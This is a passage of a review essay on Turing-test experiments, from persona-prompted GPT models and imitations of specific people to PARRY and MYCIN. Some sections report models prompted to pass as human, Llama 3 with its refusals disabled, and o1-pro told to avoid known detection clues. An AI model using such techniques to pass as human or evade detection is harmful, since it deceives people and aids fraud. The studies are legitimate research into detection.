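There is little evidence that local knowledge helped the undergraduates. They also did better than the online participants against ELIZA, which judges can identify without local knowledge, so they may have paid more attention. They asked more logic and maths questions, while the online participants asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. But the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, which also suggests they were better judges in general. The researchers had also given the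 models some local information, including which psychology courses were on offer. Whatever advantage the students had, they still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

### Why ELIZA beat some real people

ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games, slightly more than GPT-4o without a persona. GPT-4.5 without a persona didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. These results don't match any ordinary measure of ability, since GPT-4o, unlike ELIZA, can write working software.

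The traditional explanation would be the "ELIZA effect", the tendency, familiar from Weizenbaum's secretary, to attribute human qualities to very simple programs. Jones and Bergen accept that some of their judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but many took ELIZA for a human because it wasn't polite, helpful and well informed, as they had learned to expect an AI to be from products like ChatGPT. One found it sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

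A judge can reason sensibly and still take ELIZA for a human. The reasoning depends on what the judge expects machines to be like, and those expectations change as people use different machines. ELIZA might do worse with judges who had never used a helpful chatbot, or who had learned how easily a modern model can pretend to be rude.

### The charge of cheap tricks

Jones and Bergen argue that models prompted to use slang and short replies can still count as having passed. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, they say, and a model with no prompt would lose for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, and nobody would then think its success meant something different.

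Their main reply is that the three-party format sets the model against a real person in each game. To reach 50%, the model has to seem more human than its opponent in half of its games, so seeming plausibly human isn't enough. They conclude that superficial tricks alone can't make a machine succeed, though it might fail for superficial reasons.

This is partly right, because a program that only used slang would be caught as soon as it failed to follow the conversation, and the models did follow it for up to 15 minutes. But if both participants answer every question about their weekend sensibly, the judge still has to choose one, and may do so because of a superficial detail such as a typo. That fits the results fairly well, since the persona added 37 points to GPT-4.5's win rate without adding to its abilities. Comparing the model with a real person also doesn't test its knowledge of a subject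 if that person knows little about it or the judge never brings it up.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a participant matches the judge's idea of a human and avoids the judge's idea of an AI. They don't claim that it measures intelligence directly. This explains how a machine can seem more human than people do, since some people match the judge's idea better than others and a model only has to match it better than most of its opponents. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human participants might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. In 1950 a judge could reasonably expect a machine to fail at poetry or chess, so seeming human required intelligence. Now that machines are good at such things, intelligence no longer separates them from people in a judge's mind.

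On this reading, the San Diego result is solid evidence that strangers can mistake a model for a person, which matters a great deal for fraud.

### Unlimited time in Christchurch

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result at the University of Canterbury, in a paper they revised in August 2026. To follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, they set no time limit and also ran the man-woman game. They completed 37 games of each type with 185 people, and each person played only once.

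The judge sat in one room and the contestants in another. Each participant was on camera, and the experimenter waited outside. After practising on a dummy chatbot, the judge chatted with the contestants on two laptops, one for each contestant. The judge gave a verdict by sticking a note marked "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one marked "HUMAN" on the other. The researchers excluded anyone from computer science or philosophy from the games with the model, to keep out experts on machines.

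Judges identified the model, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games, but in the man-woman game they identified the man in only 16 of 37. The men therefore deceived the judge in 57% of their games, while the model did so in 3%. One sentence in the paper swaps the two identification results, but the abstract and the statistical tables match the figures given here.

The model failed badly by Turing's criterion and would also have failed by the 50% mark. The two marks were very close, since the judges' score in the man-woman game doesn't differ significantly from guessing. GPT-4.5's 73% in San Diego would have passed by either mark. The scoring rule, which Temtsin and colleagues consider one of the main faults of earlier experiments, therefore can't explain why their result differs.

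### Possible reasons for the difference

The two research groups changed many things at once. The 15-minute games are the fairest to compare with Christchurch because they are the closest in length.

| | San Diego, 15-minute games | Christchurch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Character | Introverted 19-year-old who uses slang | Student who writes formally but makes frequent errors |
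| Time | Exactly 15 minutes | No limit, median of 12 minutes |
| Setting | Online, unsupervised | University rooms, on camera |
| Games per judge | Two | One |
| Judges correct | 41% against GPT-5, 44% against Llama | 97% |

Temtsin and colleagues emphasise time, arguing that a short limit may push judges towards simple questions. They also note that GPT-5's win rate after 15 minutes was closer to 50% than GPT-4.5's after five, although the change of model could explain that. The comparison for Llama is cleaner because the model and prompt stayed the same. Among online participants, its win rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen. A fall would be expected if more time helps judges, but one of this size could easily be chance.

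Time is still the least convincing explanation for the gap. Half of the Christchurch judges decided within 12 minutes, while judges in San Diego had 15 minutes and did no better than chance. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between game length and whether the judge was right, but their data could hardly have revealed one for the model, since only one judge got it wrong. Judges who choose when to stop will also take longer over the cases they find difficult.

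The age of the model probably matters more. GPT-4-Turbo was several generations old by August 2026, and other three-party tests of models from that period had similar results. Temtsin and colleagues describe one small experiment in which the judge identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. But GPT-4 is about as old, and judges took it for human in 54% of its two-party games when it played a sassy character. So an old model can still pass, at least when the judge has no real person to compare it with.

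The prompt is the factor with the best evidence, because Jones and Bergen varied it while keeping the judges and the time limit the same. The Christchurch prompt looks much less effective than theirs. It required formal language of up to two sentences but also frequent grammatical mistakes, an odd combination in a student's chat messages. It also included an instruction to wait before answering, to imitate a person thinking and typing. A language model can't do that by itself, because it doesn't control when its text appears. Unless the chat software added a delay, the speed of the replies could have revealed that they came from a machine.

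A weak prompt and an old model may not fully explain one win in 37 games. GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo, had only the bare prompt in San Diego and won 17% of its games against undergraduates. At that rate GPT-4-Turbo should have won about six of its 37 games, with roughly a 1 in 100 chance of winning one or none. Either the Christchurch prompt was worse than a bare one or, as seems quite likely, the judges there were harder to fool. They were supervised, played one game instead of several in a row, and questioned a person from their own university. In San Diego even ELIZA won 17% of the 15-minute games, which suggests that a fair number of online verdicts were careless or eccentric.

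Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to say that language models pass the Turing test, and they think their result might extend to other models. The first claim is too strong, and they offer no evidence for the second. They showed that attentive judges can identify GPT-4-Turbo as the machine when it has this particular prompt. GPT-5 with a good persona might do far better in the same two rooms, or the judges might identify it too. Either result would separate the influence of the model and prompt from that of the setting.

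Evidence is growing that newer models pass under looser conditions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges in a Finnish-language test also did no better than chance. Models may soon pass on video too. In the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) reports in *总编辑圈点丨首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* that the San Francisco company Tavus put 54 people on one-minute video calls with its Griffin-Lite system, and 26 of them (48%) took it for a real person. That is a large improvement on the company's previous system, which fooled only 2.4%, but as in any two-party test, the 48% means little without a score for real people. A minute of video also tests the face, the voice and the timing of replies much more than what the system knows.

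### A test with 72,191 verdicts

The largest of the formal studies is *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Most of these tests were not much like Turing's game. The judge saw a single answer and said whether it came from a human or a machine, and only one of the six tasks was conversation. The others included captioning a picture, naming its main colour and word association.

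In the conversation task, judges read finished chats instead of asking questions. They recognised the human side 66% of the time and the machine side 47% of the time, an average of about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were already old when the preprint appeared. The strongest imitator was BlenderBot, an early Facebook chatbot. When two AI systems talked to each other, judges took BlenderBot for a human 67% of the time, but they recognised real people talking to each other as human only 64% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 was a slightly worse imitator than BlenderBot despite being far more capable, and a similar mismatch appeared with ELIZA and GPT-4o.

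Zhang and colleagues then built a live version in which a judge questioned one person and one model through a phone app. The judges correctly distinguished GPT-3.5-Turbo from the person every time, even when the human participants tried to pass for machines. The model sometimes refused a question and identified itself as an AI. It also had trouble expressing human values and emotions, and its replies differed from the humans' in length and speed. The researchers add that technical questions about chemistry or physics can expose a model, because it can answer them more easily than most people can.

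They repeated the live test with Llama 3, after disabling the safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests. In 188 games with 28 people, the judges no longer identified the machine every time, although they improved as the conversations got longer. The change of model may explain some of the difference, but part of it probably came from removing the refusals, which had made the machine easy to identify and had nothing to do with how much it understood.

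### When the judge is a machine

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple statistical programs to act as judges, using answers already labelled as human or machine. On picture captions, the programs correctly identified 72% of the human ones and 83% of the machine ones, compared with 67% and 46% for human judges. In the conversation task, the programs were given only single sentences rather than whole chats, but they still matched human judges at identifying people and beat them at identifying machines. They detected BlenderBot most easily, although human judges found it the hardest chatbot to detect.

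A machine that ordinary people can't tell from a human may therefore still show plenty of signs that another kind of judge can detect. However, the programs had the advantage of training on many more labelled examples than any person had seen. When the researchers trained them on only as many examples as the human judges had seen in a practice session, people did better than the programs on captions and about equally well on conversation. The programs were also less reliable at judging conversations with chatbots that weren't in their training data.

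Chatbots that act as judges without such training have a mixed record. ChatGPT did poorly in the same study until the researchers showed it one labelled conversation, and then it did somewhat better than chance. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, describes a more recent study in which seven chatbots spotted only three AI participants in 98 tests. Yet *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the newest models can often tell whether a human or an AI wrote a single text. One possible reason is that a participant in a Turing test is trying to pass as human, while the writer of an ordinary text may not be. If so, a persona can mislead a machine judge much as it can mislead a person, and replacing the undergraduates with chatbots wouldn't by itself make the general Turing test a better measure of what a model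 knows.

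## Experiments that change what the judge knows

Most of the judges so far were strangers to the people they questioned and had no special skill at spotting machines. A judge can know more about the person the machine is imitating, about how language models write, or about the topic of the conversation. Each kind of knowledge exposes a different fault. A sister may notice that her brother never uses semicolons, an editor may recognise a phrase that chatbots overuse, and an immunologist may see that an answer about T cells is wrong. Of the three, only the immunologist learns about the model's grasp of immunology. Researchers have varied the first two kinds of knowledge in experiments closer to Turing's game, but they have studied subject experts mainly through blind comparisons of written answers.

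### Friends and strangers

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, showed imitations of a volunteer to judges who knew the volunteer and judges who didn't. They built five imitations from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using about 72,700 private messages that the volunteer gave them, covering ten years. For one, they fine-tuned the model, training it further on the messages so that it picked up the volunteer's writing habits. Two others, without fine-tuning, looked up relevant old messages or stored memories before each reply and added them to the prompt. The last two combined fine-tuning with looking things up.

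The test had 60 questions. Half were everyday chat, such as what news the person had seen lately, and half asked for opinions, such as whether the person preferred big cities or small ones. Judges saw the real reply mixed with the five imitations and ranked all six by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics.

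The strangers ranked imitations from the unmodified model with stored memories significantly above the real replies (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸). The friends ranked the real replies first more often than any others, and significantly above the best imitation (p = 0.006).

The combined methods came closest to convincing the friends, unlike the imitation that strangers liked so much. Fine-tuning alone came second, and the two unmodified models came last. On the question about cities, the volunteer simply chose big cities, for the people one meets there. The unmodified model with memories gave an answer that leaned towards big cities for their opportunities but sometimes favoured the quiet of a small town. A stranger could easily find that balanced answer believable, but judges gave it the worst average rank of the five imitations.

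The experiment had only one volunteer and 12 judges. The significance tests treat every ranking as independent, although the same few people made them all, so one stranger who liked balanced answers could have strongly influenced the results. Still, carelessness can't easily explain why the two groups disagreed, because careless strangers would have ranked the replies more or less at random instead of strongly preferring one imitation.

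### The Personal Imitation Game

Judges who rank finished replies can't ask follow-up questions. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, brought back live conversation with the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players. One is the target, someone the judge knows, who chats normally, and the other is an impostor who tries to pass as the target. The judge then has to say which is the target.

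A single question about last year's birthday present could decide such a game. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore set a topic for each round, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and warned players that asking personal questions unrelated to it would disqualify them from that round's prize.

Ten groups of three people who said they knew each other well first played the game without a machine. The judges identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. In the closest group the judges were wrong all three times, and in each of the next two closest groups they were right all three times. Close friends may be both better judges and better impostors, though ten groups are too few to be sure.

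For the machine version, Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitation of the paper's lead author. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, without training it further. Its prompt included his answers to a personality questionnaire, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software added the 50 most relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages he sent or received.

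Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part in pairs, and nobody told them that a player might be a machine. In ten games, the model took the author's place, one friend pretended to be him, and the other friend judged. The judges picked the model over the friend in seven of them. In another 20 games, the model played against the author, and the judges picked the author in 13.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. The model would have needed to win nine of the ten games to show that it was more convincing than the friends, and the judges would have needed to pick the author in 15 of the 20 to show that they could recognise him. If they can recognise him 65% of the time, it would take about 85 games to have a good chance of showing it. The author was also at a disadvantage because he had to keep up two chats at once, while a separate copy of the model handled each.

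Turing's criterion suits this game quite well because the game includes human impostors. The human impostors deceived the judge in 13 of the 30 all-human rounds (43%), and the model deceived the judge in seven of its 20 games against the author (35%). By these figures the model is roughly as good an impostor as a friend, but the two rates come from different groups of people, and all 20 of the model's games involved the same target.

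Judges who noticed something wrong mostly said the model overdid the author's habits. One had seen "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. Another said the author normally saves "let's gooooo" for the end of a conversation. A third insulted the player and got no reaction, when the real author would have pushed back. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two of them had been to a bachelor party, but the model saw the same exchange and didn't respond to it.

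### Why the results seem to clash

Friends could tell the real replies from the imitations in Guo and colleagues' experiment but couldn't reliably pick out the real person in the Personal Imitation Game. These results don't necessarily conflict. The Personal Imitation Game's result, 13 out of 20, leans the same way as the friends' rankings in the other experiment and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 82%. The sample was too small to show whether friends can recognise the author. Guo and colleagues had hundreds of comparisons, enough to detect a modest preference.

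The judges' tasks also differed, since small differences in wording are easier to compare across six replies side by side than in a live chat, where the judge has to discuss the elephant while watching two players. Live questioning should make up for this, but the rule against personal questions excluded most of the questions that only a friend could ask. It may also matter that these judges thought both players were people, and so had no reason to look for signs of a machine. Only six of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected one.

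Gemini 1.5 Pro is also far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and it could read dozens of pages of old messages before each reply. So the second group of friends may have faced a better imitation. Nobody has put both systems through the same test, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the rules.

A larger experiment allowed personal topics in live conversation. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) recruited 114 judges to chat for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The best imitation was a small Llama model fine-tuned on the person's messages and given an organised store of memories. Judges accepted it as the real person in 44% of chats, compared with 71% for the real people. They could therefore detect a difference, though they also mistook their acquaintance for a machine in 29% of chats with the real person.

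| | Individual Turing Test | Personal Imitation Game | IMPersona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Rank six written replies | Choose between two players in a live chat | Judge one partner in a live chat |
| People imitated | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Judges who knew them | 7 | 20 | 114 |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, five versions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, not fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned (best version) |
| Personal questions | Opinions and everyday chat | Only if related to the set topic | Allowed |
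| Result | Real replies ranked above the best imitation | Real person chosen in 13 of 20 games | Imitation passed in 44% of chats, real people in 71% |

The larger commercial models in IMPersona, which were given a sample chat and the memories but weren't fine-tuned, did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 25% of chats and GPT-4o in 5%. They sounded too polished and too enthusiastic, however much they knew about the person. Judges did well when they asked about very recent events or where the person was at that moment. A current model with web search could probably answer questions about the news, but it wouldn't know where the person was.

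How often judges texted the person and how much experience they had with AI predicted their accuracy. Friends and even siblings did poorly if they seldom texted the person, so much of a friend's advantage seems to come from knowing how the person types. The rankings by the volunteer's friends fit this, since fine-tuning, which mainly copies style, impressed them more than looking up the volunteer's past opinions did.

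The friends in these experiments mostly relied on recognising a writing style, although a friend could in principle question a model about a shared past as thoroughly as Turing's examiner questions the poet about the sonnet. They were therefore less like subject experts than one might expect, and more like people who are good at recognising machine prose.

### Readers who know how machines write

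People without that skill can do badly even when they have a complete text. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked lay readers to distinguish poems by well-known poets from imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. The readers did slightly worse than chance because they tended to take the machine's poems for the human ones. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. Readers who knew more about poetry, or about what ChatGPT's poems are usually like, might have avoided this mistake.

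Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that five readers who often wrote or edited with language models were very good at recognising machine prose. They paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from newspapers and magazines, and a language model had written the other half to match their titles, subtitles and lengths. The five experienced readers flagged 93% of the machine's articles and about 4% of the human ones. Four others, who never used language models or never used them for writing, were close to guessing, flagging 57% of the machine's articles and about 52% of the human ones.

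The five skilled readers then judged four more batches, bringing the total to 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one. They had no training for the task and never learned which answers were right. The group is small, but luck is an unlikely explanation for its accuracy. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader among their first five, then recruited four more with a similar background, and all four did well.

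The skilled readers' most common clue was vocabulary, which they mentioned in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the unskilled readers suspected any fancy word. People make more grammar mistakes than machines, but the unskilled readers expected the opposite.

This knowledge doesn't always transfer from one model to another. One skilled reader who had never used Claude caught 80% of its articles, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Another reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, as many judges in San Diego did. That reader caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17% of those by OpenAI's more advanced o1-pro. Russell and colleagues then gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the readers used and told it to avoid them.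 The same reader missed every machine article in the new batch, though the readers' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles.

So the skill exists, at least for models of early 2025, but it may be much less useful in a Turing test. A model writing an article of several hundred words has many chances to overuse "crucial", whereas the persona prompt in San Diego included an instruction to keep most replies to fewer than five words.

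### Judging from a transcript

In a chat, a judge can make up for short replies by asking better questions. To measure how much this helps, experimenters have had other people judge finished conversations, a setup they call a displaced Turing test. In an inverted test, a language model judges the transcripts instead.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports the first displaced test, which used 500 transcripts of conversations held by other judges. Readers of the transcripts were right 49% of the time, compared with 65% for the original judges. Asking the questions seemed to make a big difference, but some of the gap may have come from who the judges were, since the readers were undergraduates and the original judges were recruited through social media.

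Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with undergraduates in both roles, and the gap almost disappeared. Judges who asked the questions were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, which isn't a significant difference. Among the readers, 73% judged real people to be human, but 84% said the same of the best persona, which ran on GPT-4o.

This result is a difficulty for the view that live questioning gives the Turing test its power. Rathi and colleagues offer two explanations: the judges may not have known which questions would expose a machine, or the models may be good enough to pass as human under questioning. Either could be true, but there is good reason to suspect the first, because when judges mostly make small talk, someone who only reads the transcript is at little disadvantage. An experiment with skilled questioners might find a much larger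 gap between them and transcript readers.

As a judge in the inverted test, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time. It called 81% of the transcripts human, including 95% of those with the persona, even though GPT-4o itself had generated the persona's replies. Newer models are often better at identifying the author of a single text, so this result is probably weak evidence of how they would do as judges.

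### Why knowing about AI didn't help

After the games in San Diego, Jones and Bergen asked the judges how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups, and even people who did research on language models had no clear advantage. Rathi and colleagues also found no effect of self-reported knowledge among their readers. These results seem hard to reconcile with the near-perfect score of the skilled readers, or with IMPersona, where experience with AI did help.

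One reason may be that the surveys measured the wrong thing. Someone can know how a language model works, or use one every day to write code, without noticing which words it overuses in prose. Russell and colleagues counted people who used models only for tasks other than writing prose as unskilled readers, but a survey about chatbot use would group them with the skilled ones. Each judge in San Diego also gave only four verdicts, so luck strongly affected individual scores, which makes any link with knowledge harder to detect.

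The persona prompt probably weakened the link further, because it removed the chatbot style that regular users have learned to recognise. Their experience could even mislead them, as it misled some judges who talked to ELIZA.

The surveys therefore don't rule out that some judges can reliably tell people from machines. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can, and offering judges incentives to get it right.

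### The case for the most discriminating judges

Cicero recorded a very similar argument in the first century BC. In one of his dialogues, Lucullus disputes the sceptics' claim that some things are impossible to tell apart. He points to poultry farmers on the island of Delos who could tell which hen had laid an egg by looking at it. They had learned to see differences between eggs that most people had not.

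This supports Hayes and Ford's complaint about unskilled judges in the Turing test. If people used the same unchanged model for ten years, they would probably get better at recognising it, and its win rate would fall. A test of whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person should use the judges most likely to find a difference.

One project has tried to select judges in this way. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Michal Lewandowski and colleagues describe the Turing Game, an online game in which two people and a chatbot chat together. The people win only if both identify the machine. Lewandowski and colleagues rate players by their record and propose to test chatbots against those with the best record. When they gave more weight to games between strong players, one chatbot's score fell from 25% to 12%.

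That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were few games and the researchers rated players and chatbots over the same period. If the wins that earned players a high rating also counted against the chatbot, its score would fall even if the players had only been lucky. A fair test would choose judges by their results in earlier games and score the chatbot only on later ones.

Turing would have excluded these judges, since he didn't want jurors who were experts on machines. His rule still makes sense for testing whether the public can be deceived. In a study of fraud, for instance, the relevant number is the win rate against ordinary people, and using professional editors as judges instead would be misleading.

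For anyone interested in what a model understands, a more serious objection is that a judge who recognises machine style learns nothing about the model's competence. Russell and colleagues didn't study whether the articles were accurate, and accuracy wasn't an important clue for their readers. One reader noticed that models often give invented people certain names. At least 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude contained an Emily or a Sarah. A judge could therefore identify an entirely accurate essay on immunology as machine-written because it mentioned an Emily, and accept an essay full of errors as human because its author had typed it carelessly in lower case.

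Some of the readers' clues do concern the quality of the thinking. Readers mentioned originality in 24% of their explanations, often complaining that a machine's article was safe and dull. They also noticed when every expert quoted in an article spoke the same way. But an article about how vaccines work can be dull and still correct, so even these clues are a poor guide to whether a model knows its subject.

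Skill at spotting machines can make a test of knowledge less informative. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model passed an immunologist's questioning with a probability of 0.60 if it knew immunology and 0.05 if it didn't. Suppose the immunologist also learns to recognise machine style and, by style alone, catches nine out of ten models that would otherwise have passed. The probabilities drop to 0.06 and 0.005. A pass would still raise the chance that the model knows immunology from 50% to 92%, but passes would be very rare. A fail would lower the chance only to 49%, compared with 30% before the immunologist learned to spot machines.

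## Topic-bound and expert-judged tests before language models

Long before language models, researchers had psychiatrists and infectious-disease specialists judge much simpler programs. These judges knew the topic but mostly weren't experts on machines, as Turing required of jurors. The psychiatric interview was an easy test for a program that understood very little, but choosing drugs for meningitis was a demanding one. Limiting the topic can therefore help either the machine or the judge.

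### PARRY and the psychiatrists

In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, and his colleagues built PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. They assumed that a paranoid person searches whatever other people say for signs of hostility. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how PARRY compared each message with stored patterns and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. The program stored its emotions as numbers. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. PARRY then chose a ready-made sentence from a list that suited the topic and the current levels of these emotions. If it recognised nothing in the message, it could ask what the interviewer meant, continue with the topic or start a new one.

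Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, believing that both were patients. According to *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter by Colby, they rated how paranoid each reply was from 0 to 9, and 33 other psychiatrists did the same from transcripts. Leaving out ties, PARRY got the higher overall rating in 15 of 35 comparisons. The psychiatrists rated carefully enough to score a "strong" version of PARRY, which had delusions about the Mafia, as more paranoid than the patients and a "weak" version as less paranoid. Patients who weren't paranoid nearly always got a zero.

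Until then, nobody had asked the psychiatrists which patient was a machine. Colby and Hilf mailed pairs of transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked them that question. This was an early displaced Turing test, in which judges read a conversation instead of taking part in it. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf then tried computer scientists, who might notice signs of a program that psychiatrists would miss, and 32 of 67 were right. Popular accounts often give the psychiatrists' score as 48%, but that was the computer scientists' score. Both groups could have been guessing, though with only 41 replies the psychiatrists' true accuracy might have been as high as 66%.

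A second version of the experiment makes PARRY's success much less impressive. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) built a program that picked PARRY's sentences at random, regardless of what the interviewer typed. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a patient's, 34 were right. Psychiatrists were wrong 49% of the time with PARRY and 51% of the time with the random program. Since a program that ignored every question passed about as often as one that responded to them, passing was no evidence that PARRY had understood anything. Colby accepted this and wrote that when a random model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

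### How paranoia excused the program

The comments the interviewers recorded during the interviews show why their expertise didn't help. In one interview PARRY brought up the underworld. The psychiatrist asked what it meant, and it replied, "Shouldn't I be?" The psychiatrist concluded that the question hadn't worked very well. When asked why it had mentioned the underworld, PARRY asked what the psychiatrist knew about it, and the psychiatrist recognised a kind of evasiveness common in paranoia. A later reply was plainly a non sequitur, but the psychiatrist thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

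Someone who knew nothing about paranoia might have found these replies odd, but the psychiatrist knew that paranoid patients avoid questions, so an evasive reply counted in PARRY's favour. Another psychiatrist, who interviewed a human patient after talking to PARRY, noticed that the human's answers had at least some connection with the questions, unlike the "previous patient's". The psychiatrist took this as a sign that the second patient was less paranoid, without realising that the first was a program.

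The set-up also made the test easier for PARRY. Colby and Hilf didn't tell the interviewers about the program, because interviewers who believed they were talking to a patient would be less likely to ask irrelevant questions. An assistant corrected the interviewers' typing errors before the messages reached PARRY, but not before they reached the patients. There were only three patients, and one took part six times. The people who did know about the program could only read transcripts, so nobody who was looking for a machine could question it. Colby and Hilf admitted that the ideal judges would know both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves, and that PARRY would fail such a test.

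Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the PARRY experiment in a 1974 letter to a computing journal. He claimed to have simulated infantile autism with equal success, using only an electric typewriter with no computer attached. The typewriter never replied to anything typed on it, which is how a patient would have behaved on the crude view of autism common at the time, so no expert could have told the transcripts apart. The comparison is a little unfair to PARRY, because psychiatrists could tell its strong version from its weak one, and a silent typewriter has nothing to vary. But Weizenbaum was right that a machine with no ability can pass if the person it imitates isn't expected to answer.

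Colby and Hilf improved on asking which patient was the machine by sending transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asking them to rate 12 separate traits. The ratings showed clear differences between PARRY and the patients. PARRY scored 3.78 for thought disorder, compared with the patients' 2.29, and the psychiatrists rated it angrier and more suspicious but only half as delusional. They also rated its understanding of language significantly worse than the patients' and not significantly better than the random program's, although PARRY did better than the random program on thought disorder and bizarreness.

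Critics still complained that PARRY had passed only weak tests. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974), Colby conceded that over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human". He thought PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew too little. The psychiatric interview tested the first two and gave interviewers little reason to test the third.

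### MYCIN and the question of acceptable advice

MYCIN, another Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections and did not play a character. It used knowledge its developers had collected from specialists, journals and hospital records. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on meningitis, which doctors often have to treat before they know which organism is causing it.

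A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford, including a medical student and five faculty specialists, prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription for each case. Yu and colleagues put the prescriptions in a standard format and a random order, then sent them to eight specialists at other institutions who had published on treating meningitis. These evaluators didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program.

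Each evaluator first wrote a recommendation for the case, then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" covers the first two ratings. A case counts as accepted by most evaluators if at least five of the eight approved.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
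|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Doctors who treated the patient | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
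| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first by only two ratings, so the result is good evidence that it matched the Stanford specialists on these cases but poor evidence that it was better. The medical student in effect served as a positive control. The evaluators rejected 70% of the student's prescriptions, which shows that they could recognise bad ones. Psychiatrists showed no comparable ability when they tried to tell the random version of PARRY from a patient.

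The evaluators often disagreed with one another, so MYCIN's 65% doesn't mean it was wrong 35% of the time. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four had added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. Yu and colleagues therefore also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified.

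That check alone isn't enough, because a doctor can pass it by prescribing several drugs at once. The doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of them. Recognising this overprescribing takes medical judgement as well as a list of correct diagnoses.

The evaluators judged whether each prescription was acceptable, not whether it came from a machine, as in Turing's test. How human a program seems does not matter when the question is whether its prescription is acceptable. If Yu and colleagues had asked which prescription came from a machine, the evaluators might have chosen MYCIN's because it was so thorough, or the student's because it was so poor. Neither choice would have shown whether MYCIN's patients would be well treated.

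The drawback is that nobody could ask a follow-up question. An examiner like the one in Turing's sonnet dialogue would have asked why MYCIN preferred penicillin and what it would prescribe if the patient were allergic. MYCIN could justify its recommendations when a physician asked, but Yu and colleagues didn't test those explanations. They also acknowledged that ten cases is a small number. The evaluators' 800 ratings don't make up for having so few patients, since a program that happened to suit these ten might do worse on another ten.

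### The first Loebner contests

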